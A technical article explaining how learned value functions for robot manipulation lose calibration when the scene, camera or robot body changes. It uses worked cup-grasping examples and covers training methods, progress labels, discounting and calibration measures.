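# Calibration of learned value functions when a robot's scene or body changes

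## Value functions in robot learning and what it means for one to be calibrated

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward, a value function is a learned function that predicts how well a robot will do from its current situation. It outputs a number, usually based on a few camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Engineers use that number to train the robot's controller, choose between possible movements, sort recorded data, and stop an attempt that is going wrong. A value function that trains or steers a controller is also called a critic.

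A laboratory might train a critic on one arm at one table. When the gripper has a firm hold on the cup, the critic outputs 0.8, and the arm finishes the job in about 80 of 100 such attempts. If the laboratory then runs the same critic with a different arm at a different table, the critic may again output 0.8 at that point in the task, even though the new arm finishes the job in only 50 of 100 attempts.

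The critic's value no longer matches the new arm's success rate, but it may still be useful. If the critic gives 0.6 to a loose grasp and the new arm succeeds from loose grasps 30 times in 100, the critic's values can still separate good grasps from bad ones. Whether that is enough depends on what the laboratory uses the values for.

### States, policies and returns

The state s is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including positions, speeds, the weight of the cup and the friction at the fingertips. The robot receives only an observation, which consists of camera images and joint readings. *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the state from the observation because a single frame can miss motion and the progress of a contact, both of which a critic needs. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a report from the company Physical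 Intelligence, treats the observation as if it were the state and calls this a common simplification.

A policy π is the rule that picks the robot's action a. In much current work it is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns images and an instruction into movements. After each action the robot collects a reward r, which in manipulation is often 1 on success and 0 at every other step. The return is the sum of rewards from step t to the end of the attempt:

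G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One recorded attempt, or rollout, yields one return from a given state. A second rollout from the same state may yield another, because grasps slip. The value function is the average over all of them:

V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

Q^π(s, a) = E[G_t | s_t = s, a_t = a]

Q is the value of taking a given first action and then following the policy. The advantage, Q − V, measures how much better that action is than what the policy does on average.

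The superscript π indicates that the true value depends on the policy. If the policy is retrained to lift more slowly and drops fewer cups, the true value of "firm grasp" rises even though the grasp is the same. Replacing the arm also changes the true value, because the same policy's actions then lead to different next states and a different average return. The laboratory's critic may therefore have been right to predict 0.8 for the old arm, even if the correct value for the new arm is 0.5.

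Value functions trained for the same robot on the same dataset can still estimate the value of different policies. Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) point out in *Steering Your Generalists* that some training algorithms estimate the value of the behaviour that produced the data, while others aim for the value of the best policy the data can support. Amin and colleagues first train their critic on human demonstrations, and with each round of data collection the policy it evaluates shifts towards a mixture of the demonstrators and the learned policy. Whether a value is correct therefore depends on the policy and the robot.

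### Two ways to train a critic

The simpler method is regression on observed returns, also called Monte Carlo training. The robot runs each attempt to its end, and the network is trained to predict the return from every step. Fei and colleagues minimise the squared difference between prediction and return, with returns rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Amin and colleagues sort returns into 201 bins, train the network to predict a distribution over the bins, and take its mean as the value. Both train on returns that actually occurred, though the return from a single rollout depends a good deal on luck.

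Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces most of the observed return with a prediction. The target for V(s_t) is r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)), the next reward plus the critic's own discounted output one step later. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a network f that predicts success from the history h_t of an attempt. At every step but the last, the loss is (f(h_t) − f(h_(t+1)))². At the last step it is (f(h_T) − y)², where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Only the last step uses the outcome directly, and training carries its influence back to earlier predictions. An older, frozen copy of the network supplies the targets so that they do not change with every update.

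Training each value prediction to match the prediction at the next step reduces noise, because the estimate can draw on outcomes from other rollouts that pass through similar states. However, a wrong prediction at one step becomes the target for the step before it. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such errors can affect the scale of the final values.

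The gain from temporal-difference (TD) training depends on the network. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested predictors on 532 rollouts of a real WidowX arm in eight pick-and-place tasks, and measured the mean squared difference between predicted success and outcome. On tasks held out of training, TD lowered this error from 0.213 to 0.153 for a network with memory. For a small network without memory, the error rose slightly, from 0.164 to 0.169.

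### Three quantities called "value"

Robotics papers use "value" to mean expected discounted return, the probability of success, or progress through the task on a scale from 0 to 1. A critic's output of 0.8 can therefore be accurate under one definition but not another.

Success probability is a special case of expected return. If the only reward is a 1 for success at the end, and the discount factor γ is 1, the average return from a state is the fraction of attempts that succeed from there. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) relies on this equality. With a discount factor below 1, the value also depends on how many steps success takes, so it no longer equals the probability of success. If γ = 0.99, an arm that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a value of 0.99^50, or about 0.61. An arm that is certain to succeed in 100 steps has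 a value of about 0.37, which would be wrong to read as a 37% chance of success.

Progress is even further removed from the probability of success. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) trains its value model on successful attempts with the target t/T, the current step divided by the length of the attempt, except around moments where the robot retries something. *ROVER* (2025), a method for reasoning about robot videos, also defines its value function as progress between 0 and 1. A target of t/T contains no information about risk. Step 90 of a successful 100-step attempt gets 0.9 whether the last insertion always works or works one time in three. If the laboratory's 0.8 was a progress score, success in half the attempts does not contradict it.

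Papers also define value differently, which adds to the confusion. Amin and colleagues train their value function to predict the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure, and scale the result for each task to lie between −1 and 0. *ViVa* (2026), whose value model builds on a video generator, uses the fraction of the attempt that remains and adds 1 if the attempt fails. Lower values are therefore better on this scale, and 0.8 means that four-fifths of a successful attempt remains.

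The meaning of a value can even change within one network. In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first train their network on t/T, then switch to TD learning with a reward for success. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that the meaning of a score depends on its calibration and on the quantity it is supposed to approximate. Anyone using a critic that someone else trained should establish what that quantity is before testing the critic.

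### Calibration and ordering

A value function is calibrated if, among all states to which it gives the value v, the average return is v:

E[G | V(s) = v] = v

A critic is calibrated if, across all the moments when it outputs a value v, the returns G that follow average v. For example, the returns following outputs of 0.8 should average 0.8. A reliability diagram plots this comparison for every level of v. The average covers the states that a particular policy visits on a particular robot, so the same network can be calibrated on one arm and badly miscalibrated on another. For a progress model, calibration is undefined until someone specifies which measured quantity replaces G.

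van der Laan and Kallus also study a variant, Bellman calibration, in which the next reward plus the discounted next prediction stands in for the full return. *Cal-QL* (2023), a method for training critics on recorded data, uses the word in another sense altogether. Its training penalty pushes down the values of actions that the policy proposes, and stops pushing once they fall below the value of a reference policy. A critic trained that way can still fail the equation above.

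Ordering is separate from calibration. A value function orders situations correctly if it gives better ones higher values, whatever the size of the numbers. Suppose the laboratory starts its new arm 100 times from each of four situations, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for success.

| Situation | Critic's value | Successes in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper beside the cup | 0.45 | 10 |
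| Loose grasp | 0.60 | 30 |
| Firm grasp | 0.80 | 50 |
| Cup above the shelf | 0.95 | 80 |

The critic ranks the four situations correctly, but each of its values is off by 0.15 to 0.35. A measure that compares only ranks, such as value-order correlation (VOC), cannot detect this error. If the four situations are equally common, the arm succeeds in 42.5% of attempts overall, so a critic that always outputs 0.425 is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish a firm grasp from a loose one. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues make the same point about any predictor that always outputs the average success rate.

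A critic with the wrong scale is easier to fix than one that predicts a constant. With enough trials on the new arm, someone can correct the critic in the table by relabelling 0.45 as 0.10, 0.60 as 0.30 and so on. Relabelling a constant cannot restore the differences between grasps. Van der Laan and Kallus state the general rule that adjusting the output afterwards can remove systematic errors of scale but cannot recover information missing from the original prediction.

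Measurements on real robots also show that a score can rank rollouts well without being calibrated. SAFE, a failure detector by Gu and colleagues, computes its scores from the internal activations of a VLA. One version sums these scores over time, so its output is not a probability. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that, on WidowX tasks held out of training, this version ranked a failed rollout as riskier than a successful one in 83% of pairs. None of the predictors trained to output a probability exceeded 73%. Across all their learned predictors and benchmarks, lower squared error tended to go with better ranking (a rank correlation of −0.69). This is partly because squared error penalises poor separation of successes from failures as well as miscalibration.

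### What each use of a value requires

**Training signal.** A value function used as a training signal must get the differences between values right. This is a stricter requirement than ranking states correctly, but a weaker one than full calibration. Amin and colleagues estimate an action's advantage as the rewards over the next few steps, plus the value at the end of them, minus the value at the start. They label the action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and train the policy with that label as an extra input. The subtraction cancels an error only if it affects both values equally. In the table, firming up a loose grasp raises the critic's value by 0.20, which matches the true gain, but lifting the cup from a firm grasp to the shelf raises it by 0.15, when the true gain is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.18, the lift would not be labeled positive, although it is the more valuable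 step and the critic ranks all four situations correctly.

*Event2Reward* (2026) uses a training reward that is more tolerant of errors in predicted progress. It adds γ·p_(t+1) − p_t to the ordinary reward, where p is predicted progress, set to zero once the attempt has ended. Over a whole attempt, the discounted sum of these terms equals −p_0, the negative of the first prediction, which no later action can change. Predictions of the wrong size therefore cannot change which policy is best in the long run, but they do change the feedback at each step, and so what the robot learns from a limited number of attempts.

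**Choice among candidate actions.** Nakamoto and colleagues sample several actions from a policy, compute Q for each, and can execute the one with the highest value. This only requires Q to rank the actions correctly at a single moment. A critic may rank the stages of a task perfectly and still give the same value to two grasps a centimetre apart, one of which will slip. Their results suggest that most of the benefit comes from correct ranking, because one Q-function improved five different policies even though its outputs cannot have been the true values of all five.

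They also describe a softer rule that draws an action at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q/β) for a chosen temperature β. Under this rule, the size of the gaps between Q-values affects the choice. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.10 makes the better of two actions 2.7 times as likely as the other. If the gap in the critic's estimates shrinks to 0.02 on a new robot, the odds fall to a nearly even 1.2 to 1.

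**Data selection.** *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robotic value models, lists selecting and reweighting training data among the uses of such scores. Keeping the best third of one robot's rollouts requires values that rank them correctly. Keeping every rollout that scores above 0.7 requires the values themselves to be accurate, because on the new arm that rule would keep firm grasps that fail half the time. Ranking rollouts from several robots together requires values that are comparable between robots, which people may overlook when they pool data. If the values are accurate on the old arm but 0.3 too high on the new one, the new arm's mediocre attempts will fill the list of best rollouts, even if the values rank each arm's rollouts correctly.

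**Failure monitoring.** A rule such as "stop when the chance of success falls below 0.4" depends on the size of the critic's value. The critic in the table never goes below 0.45, so the robot would continue from a position where it fails nine times in ten. An engineer can avoid this by fitting the threshold to the score. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use a set of successful rollouts to choose a limit for each time step, so that a new successful rollout stays within all the limits with a chosen probability. This makes a usable alarm out of a score that only ranks well, such as SAFE's. The guarantee holds only if the new rollouts come from the same conditions as those used to set the limits, and a new arm or table changes those conditions.

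## Why a change of scene or robot makes value estimates wrong

A new table and a new arm can each make a critic's value wrong, for different reasons. The new table changes the picture that the critic receives, while the new arm changes how often the task succeeds or how long it takes. For any single state s, the error in the new setting is a sum of three parts:

- the picture effect, V̂(o_new) − V̂(o_old), which is how far the critic's output V̂ moves when it receives the new image of the state instead of the old one
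- the original error, V̂(o_old) − V_old(s), which the critic already made in the source setting
- the change in true value, V_old(s) − V_new(s)

Suppose the laboratory's critic correctly assigns a value of 0.80 to a firm grasp in the old setting. At a new table with a new arm, it assigns 0.70 to the same grasp, but the true value is 0.50. The new image lowered the critic's output by 0.10 and the new arm lowered the true value by 0.30, so the estimate is now 0.20 too high. If the new image had lowered the output by 0.30, the estimate would have been correct by coincidence, and a change in lighting could have made it wrong again.

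Trials on the new arm measure the total error but not its parts. To separate the parts, a test has to change one thing at a time. Liu and colleagues attempt this in RoboValue by varying appearance, lighting and clutter in one set of recordings and the robot in another. But the new robot comes with its own cameras and grippers, so the effect of the changed images is still mixed with the change in true value.

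### Which part of the interaction changed

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a finer classification. They write one step of a robot's interaction with the world as a product of five probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

At the start of an attempt, p(s) describes the initial state: where the cup stands, what it weighs, and what else is on the table. If only p(s) changes, every state keeps its true value, but calibration can still fail because it is an average over states. Suppose the critic gives 0.80 to a firm grasp on any cup, and such grasps lead to success 90 times in 100 with light cups and 70 times in 100 with heavy ones. The critic is calibrated at a site with equal numbers of both. At a site where nine cups in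 ten are heavy, the average success rate drops to 0.72, so the critic's estimate is too high.

Moving a camera or changing its lens alters the observation term p(o | s), which describes how a state becomes an image. A new arm, a weaker motor or a worn gripper pad alters the dynamics term p(s′ | s, a), which describes what happens after an action. The reward term p(r | s, a, s′) changes if the new site counts a cup as delivered only when it stands upright. The deployed policy, p(a | s, o), can change when engineers compress the network to fit a smaller computer and the rounding alters some of its actions.

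A visual shift, as used here, can therefore change either p(o | s) or p(s). Moving the camera changes p(o | s), while a new tablecloth or extra clutter changes p(s) because it is part of the starting scene. An embodiment shift changes the dynamics and usually the observations too, because the arm appears in the images and often carries a camera.

Two changes can also cancel each other out in the images. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent with a correct camera starts 70% of its attempts on the left. Later it starts only 30% of them there, but the camera now swaps left and right, so it still shows "left" 70% of the time. The image statistics stay the same until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. Comparing new images with training images would not detect either change, although a critic would be assigning left-hand values to right-hand states.

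### When only the picture changes

A critic's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the rest of the network computes a value from them. Training constrains the value only for features like those of the training images. Under a new lamp, the encoder may give a firm grasp the features of a loose one, or features unlike any seen in training, for which the value could be almost anything. If the change in the image shifts all values by the same amount, their order stays the same. But if a shadow covers the cup only while the arm lifts it, the critic may score the lift as a setback.

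Training labels can make this worse. In *UR-VC*, a method for correcting progress labels, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that when similar states carry different labels, a network may fit the difference using appearance or texture. If the slow demonstrations happened to use a blue tablecloth, the network can learn to associate blue with low progress, and a blue table at the new site then lowers every value estimate.

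A visual shift leaves the true value unchanged only if the robot keeps acting as before, and it may not, because the policy usually uses the same cameras as the critic. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, tested Cosmos-Policy, a policy built on a video-generation model, on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The policy normally succeeds in 98% of attempts. Its success rate was 48% in a test that changed the camera's elevation by 23 degrees and 60% in one that zoomed the view out by a factor of 1.5. These tests also changed the arm's response, but the researchers had corrected for that before measuring both figures.

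The arm could still do these tasks, but the policy's true value had fallen by about half. A critic completely unaffected by the camera change would have kept predicting 98%, which was far too optimistic. The error comes entirely from the critic only when the robot's behaviour does not depend on the changed view, as when a person operates the arm by remote control.

### When the robot changes

A new body changes the true value through the dynamics. The value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation, which averages the next reward plus the discounted next value over the policy's actions and their possible results:

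V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · [r + γ·V^π(s′)]

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) show in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* that when the dynamics shift in a known way, the value function obeys the same kind of equation, with only the transition probabilities replaced. A critic can therefore satisfy the old equation exactly and still be wrong on a new robot arm. Making the new images look like the old ones will not fix this, because the error comes from the changed dynamics.

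A fixed policy's success rate can change greatly when the robot's body changes. Han and Niranjani (2026), in *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, ran π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on several simulated bodies without retraining it. It succeeded in 70 of 80 attempts on a KUKA arm with a full-strength wrist, but in only 29 from the same starting states when the wrist motors had a quarter of their strength. Restoring the wrist's strength turned about 40% of the failures into successes, which suggests that the weak wrist caused much of the drop.

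An embodiment shift can also change which tasks a policy does better on. On the weak-wristed KUKA, π0 succeeded in 42% of attempts at tasks that vary the objects and 61% at tasks that vary their layout. On a Panda arm, the type π0 had trained on, with commands delayed by 0.2 seconds, it succeeded in 77% and 45%. A critic that correctly gave the object tasks a higher average value on the delayed Panda would rank the two groups in the wrong order on the KUKA, and a single correction factor for the new robot would not fix the order.

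### How speed alone changes a discounted value

Some new bodies succeed as often as the old one but take longer. Suppose both arms always succeed, with a reward of 1 at success and a discount of 0.99 per step. If the old arm needs 100 more steps, the value is 0.99^100, or 0.366. If the new arm does everything at half speed, it needs 200 steps from the same situation, and the true value is 0.134. The old critic's estimate is too high by a factor of 2.7.

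| Steps left on the old arm | Critic's value | True value at half speed | Critic too high by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.366 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 2.7 |

At half speed, the true value of each state is the square of its old value, γ^(2n) = (γ^n)², so the critic still ranks states correctly. Multiplying all its values by a constant would not correct them, because they are too high by a factor that grows with distance from the goal.

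A faster control rate causes the same problem even if the robot moves at the same speed. If the old controller issued 10 commands a second and the new one issues 20, a ten-second motion takes 200 steps instead of 100. To keep the same discount per second, the discount per step has to rise from 0.99 to √0.99, or about 0.995. Returns from the new robot should use this adjusted discount when they are compared with the old critic's estimates.

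A robot's speed does not affect a critic that predicts success probability if attempts have no time limit. With a limit of H steps, Han and Niranjani give the drop in success probability for a body that is s times slower as F(H) − F(H/s), where F(h) is the original body's chance of succeeding within h steps. Suppose the original arm succeeds within 200 steps in 95% of attempts but within 100 steps in only 60%. At half speed with a 200-step limit, its success rate falls to 60%, although it makes no new mistakes. Han and Niranjani roughly doubled the benchmark's usual limits so that slow bodies would not fail just because they were slow.

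Discounting also mixes speed with reliability, which matters when comparing robots. A fast arm that needs 100 steps and fails half the time has a value of 0.183. A slow arm that needs 200 steps and never fails has a value of 0.134. Both values are correct, but a laboratory that selects data by discounted value would favor data from the fast arm, even though it fails half the time.

### Labels that contain one robot's timing

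Progress labels of the form t/T, the current step divided by the total number of steps, change when a new robot slows down more in some phases than in others. If the new arm does everything at half speed, both t and T double and each stage keeps its label. But suppose the old arm takes 40 steps to grip a cup and another 60 to shelve it, so a firm grasp is labeled 0.40. If a new arm with a slower gripper takes 100 steps to grip the cup and the same 60 to shelve it, the same grasp should be labeled 100/160, or about 0.63. A progress model trained on the old arm will still predict 0.40, because its labels reflect how the old arm divided its time.

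A uniform slowdown still affects progress measured over a fixed number of steps. Zhao and colleagues point out that the label always rises by H/T over H steps of an attempt of length T, whatever the robot did. Over ten steps, it rises by 0.10 in a 100-step attempt and 0.05 in a 200-step attempt. A rule that marks actions as good when the gain exceeds 0.08 would accept all of the fast arm's actions, including its slips, and reject all of the slow arm's.

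Zhao and colleagues estimated how often t/T labels miss a loss of progress, using 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding cloth. For each frame, they found similar-looking frames in other recordings and averaged their t/T labels. By this averaged measure, 13.4% of frames came just before a loss of progress, such as when a slipping grasp put wrinkles back into the cloth. The original t/T labels cannot fall during a recording, so they show none of these losses. The researchers had no direct measurement of true progress to check their estimate against.

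Averaging works here because the timing errors in different recordings are independent and tend to cancel. It would not remove a delay shared by every recording from one robot. If the old gripper is always slow to close, the same distortion appears in all 150 recordings and remains in the average.

The starting position can also distort progress labels. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) describes a task in which a robot has to leave a doll lying on its back. The 150 demonstrations last between 5.9 and 53.0 seconds, mostly because some dolls only need a push, which takes about 17 seconds on average, while others need a flip first, which brings the average to about 28 seconds. If the flip takes the first 11 seconds, a label based on the fraction of time elapsed is 11/28, or 0.39, for a doll that has just been flipped, but 0 for a doll that starts in the same pose. *Progress Predicts Policy*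 therefore uses the time remaining (time-to-go), which is about 17 seconds for both.

Time-to-go solves that problem but depends directly on speed. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a slow but correct attempt has more time to go than a fast one in the same task state. *RynnValue* (2026), a value model that predicts the seconds left until completion, shuffles the order of frames in training so that the network cannot just count them. In one recorded attempt, its score dropped when the robot undid some of its work, while the score from a model that predicts normalised progress barely changed. However, shuffling does not change the training targets, which still come from the timing of the robot that made the recordings.

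Time-based labels also assume that each scene occurs only once in a task. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) trained a progress monitor on a mirrored sequence, in which the same views return with different labels, and the monitor's predictions showed no correlation with the labels. A new robot can create a milder version of this conflict on an ordinary task if it often drops the cup and tries again, because the view "gripper beside the cup" then appears both early and late in the same attempt. Pooling recordings from robots with different timing has a similar effect, because the same pose gets different labels that push the shared network's weights in opposite directions.

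### Changes that no single image shows

Some changes to a robot don't alter the camera image. One example is a change in actuation gain, the amount of motion an arm produces for a given command. After a technician retunes the controller or bolts a heavier tool to the wrist, the first frame of the next attempt can be identical to an earlier one, but the same command moves the arm a different distance or to a lower position. Liu, Xie and colleagues define an actuation shift as a change in how commands become motion that can't be seen until the arm moves.

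In an experiment on LIBERO-Spatial with the camera unchanged, tripling the controller's stiffness cut Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 98% to 15%, and a downward force of 30 newtons on the end of the arm cut it to 9%. Success stayed at 98% with a delay of one control step and fell to 92% with a delay of two. The experiment did not test a critic, but one that had correctly learned to output 0.98 for the first frame would still output 0.98 with the stiffer controller or the added force, because it would receive the same frame. The true value would be 0.15 or 0.09.

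The error should be largest at the start of an attempt, because later frames can show the effects of the change. In a small test on a real arm, a 200-gram weight made the robot carry a cube too low, so the cube hit the block it was supposed to go beside. The policy succeeded in four of ten attempts with the weight and in eight of ten after the researchers corrected its commands, but ten trials per condition are too few to establish a difference. A critic might detect from frames of the moving cube that it is too low. A weak gripper is even harder to detect, because its fingers can close around a cup as usual and the grasp can look firm until the cup slips.

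Training on more varied images does not solve this. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and altered eleven properties of the robot's hardware and setup, including camera mounting, actuation gain, control rate and gripper pads. Across nine VLAs, success fell from 93% with the normal setup to 77% at medium severity and 51% at the highest. Policies trained on altered images were no more robust to faults that left the images unchanged.

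For a critic that reads one frame, there is a limit that no amount of training can remove. Let z stand for the hidden property, such as the grip force. The prediction with the lowest squared error is an average over the possible values of z:

E[G | o] = Σ_z P(z | o) · E[G | o, z]

If half the training data come from a strong gripper that succeeds 80% of the time from a given view, and half from a weak one that succeeds 50% of the time, the best single estimate for that view is 0.65. This estimate is calibrated over the combined data, but it is too low for the strong gripper and too high for the weak one.

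A critic can do better only with evidence of how the robot responds to commands. *Reflective VLA* (Lian, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives its policy a short history of observations, each paired with the action taken and the observation that followed. This raised average success by 5.4 percentage points on LIBERO-Plus, a set of altered LIBERO tasks. The paper's comparisons indicate that the gain came from seeing the results of actions, not from a longer history alone. A critic would plausibly benefit for the same reason, but this experiment did not test one.

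Liu, Xie and colleagues collect the evidence before the task begins. Over 30 control steps, the arm pushes along or around one axis at a time, twice in one direction and twice back. The size of the response gives the gain, the time before it starts gives the delay, and any displacement left at the end indicates a constant force such as a weight. In simulation, the average error in the estimated gain was 3.2% for gains within the range used in training, and the estimated delay was correct in all 360 probes. Someone about to reuse a critic can run the same kind of check, though it measures only the arm's motion, not its grip force.

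### How continued training spreads an error

Everything so far assumes that the critic stays fixed. If it keeps training with TD on the new robot, an error in one state's value also enters the targets for earlier states.

The cup example shows how far this goes. Assume that γ is 1 and that each situation leads either to the next one or to a dropped cup, which is worth 0. On the new arm, a gripper beside the cup reaches a loose grasp one time in three, a loose grasp becomes firm 60% of the time, and a firm grasp gets the cup above the shelf 62.5% of the time. From there the arm succeeds 80% of the time, but the old critic gives 0.95. Training then corrects all the values except this last one:

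| Situation | Old critic | After TD training, last value still wrong | True value on the new arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper beside the cup | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Loose grasp | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Firm grasp | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Cup above the shelf | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

TD training has corrected most of the error, because the targets now reflect how often the new arm drops the cup. But every value is still 19% too high, because the last value is 19% too high and the others are computed from it. The target for a firm grasp, for instance, is 0.625 × 0.95, or 0.59. The remaining error disappears only when the critic learns from what happens above the shelf, and only 12 or 13 of every 100 attempts that start beside the cup get that far. A new robot that often fails early therefore produces few of the outcomes needed to correct the values.

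TD training can spread value errors from one stage of a task to earlier stages, so a value can be wrong far from the source of the problem. For example, if a lamp at the new site makes a late stage look unfamiliar, the resulting error can spread to earlier stages whose images the critic interprets correctly. When actions are chosen by their predicted value, those with overestimated values also tend to be chosen.

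In the critic of Yu and colleagues, old labels can enter this process through the target R + γ^H · V(s_(t+H)), where R is the discounted reward collected over the H steps in between. An error in the value of the later state reaches the earlier one multiplied by γ^H. The network first trains on t/T, so its first TD targets contain the timing of the demonstrations, which real outcomes have to replace gradually.

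Yu and colleagues also add a more direct signal from attempts in which a person takes over from a robot in difficulty. They treat the part before the takeover as an attempt that ended with no reward. The target at that point doesn't use a prediction of later value, so an error in that prediction can't affect it. Some of these states may have been recoverable, so they mix this target with one from the complete attempt.

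### Why Q has one more way to fail

A value function V that reads only images gets the same kind of input whatever commands the robot uses. Q also takes the action as input, so it depends on what the numbers in a command mean. Suppose a command of 0.5 moved the old gripper one centimetre, the distance needed to centre it on the cup, and Q learned to rate that command highest. On an arm with twice the gain, 0.5 moves the gripper two centimetres and overshoots. The best command is now 0.25, but Q still rates 0.5 highest, so its ranking is wrong even if the image is identical and the arm can do the task.

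A critic trained on joint angles for a seven-joint arm cannot accept commands for a six-joint arm, so the software will stop with an error. Changes to the action space are harder to notice when the commands stay the same length. The π0 model in Han and Niranjani's tests, for example, uses seven numbers for position, rotation and gripper, rescaled by the statistics of its training data. If another robot's software rescales its commands by different statistics, Q will accept the numbers and score a motion the robot will not make.

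The image-only V avoids this error, but its value can still be too high, because the policy may keep sending commands that overshoot. For a simple change in gain or constant force, correcting the commands can be easier than correcting either critic. Liu, Xie and colleagues divide each command by the measured gain and add an offset, so that the arm makes the motion the policy intended. This raised success with the stiffer controller from 15% to 96%, which should also bring the true values back close to those the critic learned. With a softer controller on another set of tasks, however, the same correction lowered success from 79% to 62%.

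The table lists the signs that help to tell these shifts apart.

| Shift | What stays true | What breaks | Visible sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New light, background or camera position | What the arm can do; the true value too, if the policy acts as before | The critic's reading of the image, and possibly the order | Values change between two views of the same state |
| New mix of objects or starting positions | The true value of each state | Calibration, which averages over states | Different objects or layouts at the start |
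| Uniformly slower body | Order; t/T labels; success probability without a time limit | Discounted values and time-to-go | Successful attempts take longer |
| Body that is slower in some phases | Success probability without a time limit | t/T labels, as well as discounted values | The share of time spent in each phase changes |
| Weaker arm or different gripper | The rules of the task | The true value, and sometimes the order | More failures from the same starting states |
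| Hidden change in gain, load or grip force | The first image, and so the critic's first output | The true value | None in a single frame; later, motion that does not match the command, or slips |
| New command units or controller | The input to an image-only V | Q's ranking of actions | The same command produces a different motion |
| New success rule or time limit | Images and motion | The true value | None in the images; only the task definition differs |

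## Measuring calibration on the new robot or in the new scene

These signs help to identify a shift, but they don't give the size of the error in the critic's values. To measure it, someone has to run the robot in the new setting and compare the critic's values with the returns that follow. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the policy whose value is under test.
2. Run it in the new setting and keep every attempt, including the failures.
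3. Compute the return that followed each recorded state.
4. Sort the states into bins by the critic's value.
5. Plot the average return in each bin against the average value.

### Collecting the rollouts

A fixed policy means the same network weights, control rate and time limit throughout the test, because changing any of these changes the true value. If the critic helps choose actions, it should stay on, because it is then part of the policy. The test also needs a rule for handling attempts in which a person intervenes. Excluding them would mostly remove attempts that were going badly and make the new arm look better than it is.

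Human demonstrations on the new arm can't replace rollouts of the policy itself. Almost all demonstrations succeed, so they don't show how often the policy fails, and they miss the awkward positions that only the policy gets into. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a failure detector called STAC wrongly classified successful rollouts as failures when it was calibrated on demonstrations instead of the policy's own rollouts.

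A person should label each attempt as a success or a failure, preferably without seeing the critic's values. Automatic judges exist, but they can also be less accurate on a new robot. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested a vision-language model that looks at frames from a finished attempt and outputs the probability that it succeeded. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95% for an arm that appeared in its training data, but 78% on 459 attempts from laboratories and robots that were not in that data. If a judge labels 20% of successes as failures and makes no other errors, a true success rate of 0.80 appears as 0.64, and a calibrated critic's values seem 0.16 too high on average. People can also be unsure. One person labelled 200 community recordings for Chen and found 65 too ambiguous to count as a success or a failure, so it helps to define success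 before the first attempt.

Returns are easiest to compute backwards from the end of the attempt, with G_T = r_T and G_t = r_t + γ·G_(t+1). If γ is 1 and the only reward is a 1 for success, every state in a successful attempt has a return of 1 and every state in a failed one has a return of 0. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* treats such an outcome as a single binary draw from the state's success probability, so the next step averages over many states. If the critic predicts another quantity, such as the number of steps left, that quantity replaces the return. A progress model needs a reference for true progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) builds one that accounts for task stages and mistakes, and measures the average absolute difference between it and the prediction.

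### Reading the reliability diagram

The plot from the last step is the reliability diagram. The critic's values are calibrated where points lie on the diagonal and too high where points lie below it. In the cup example, the points are (0.45, 0.10), (0.60, 0.30), (0.80, 0.50) and (0.95, 0.80), all below the diagonal.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal:

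ECE = Σ_k (n_k / N) · |v̄_k − Ḡ_k|

Here n_k is the number of the N states that fall in bin k, v̄_k is their average value, and Ḡ_k is their average return. For the cup example, the calibration error is (0.35 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15)/4, or 0.275.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted success probability and the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues split it into two parts, where η is the success rate among states that receive the value V:

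Brier = E[(V − η)²] + E[η·(1 − η)]

The first part is the squared calibration error. The second is small when the critic separates states that nearly always lead to success from states that nearly always lead to failure. The table compares the laboratory's critic with a constant and with the same critic after replacing each value with its observed success rate. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher value, with ties counted as half.

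| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory's critic | 0.275 | 0.259 | 0.79 |
| Constant 0.425 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.50 |
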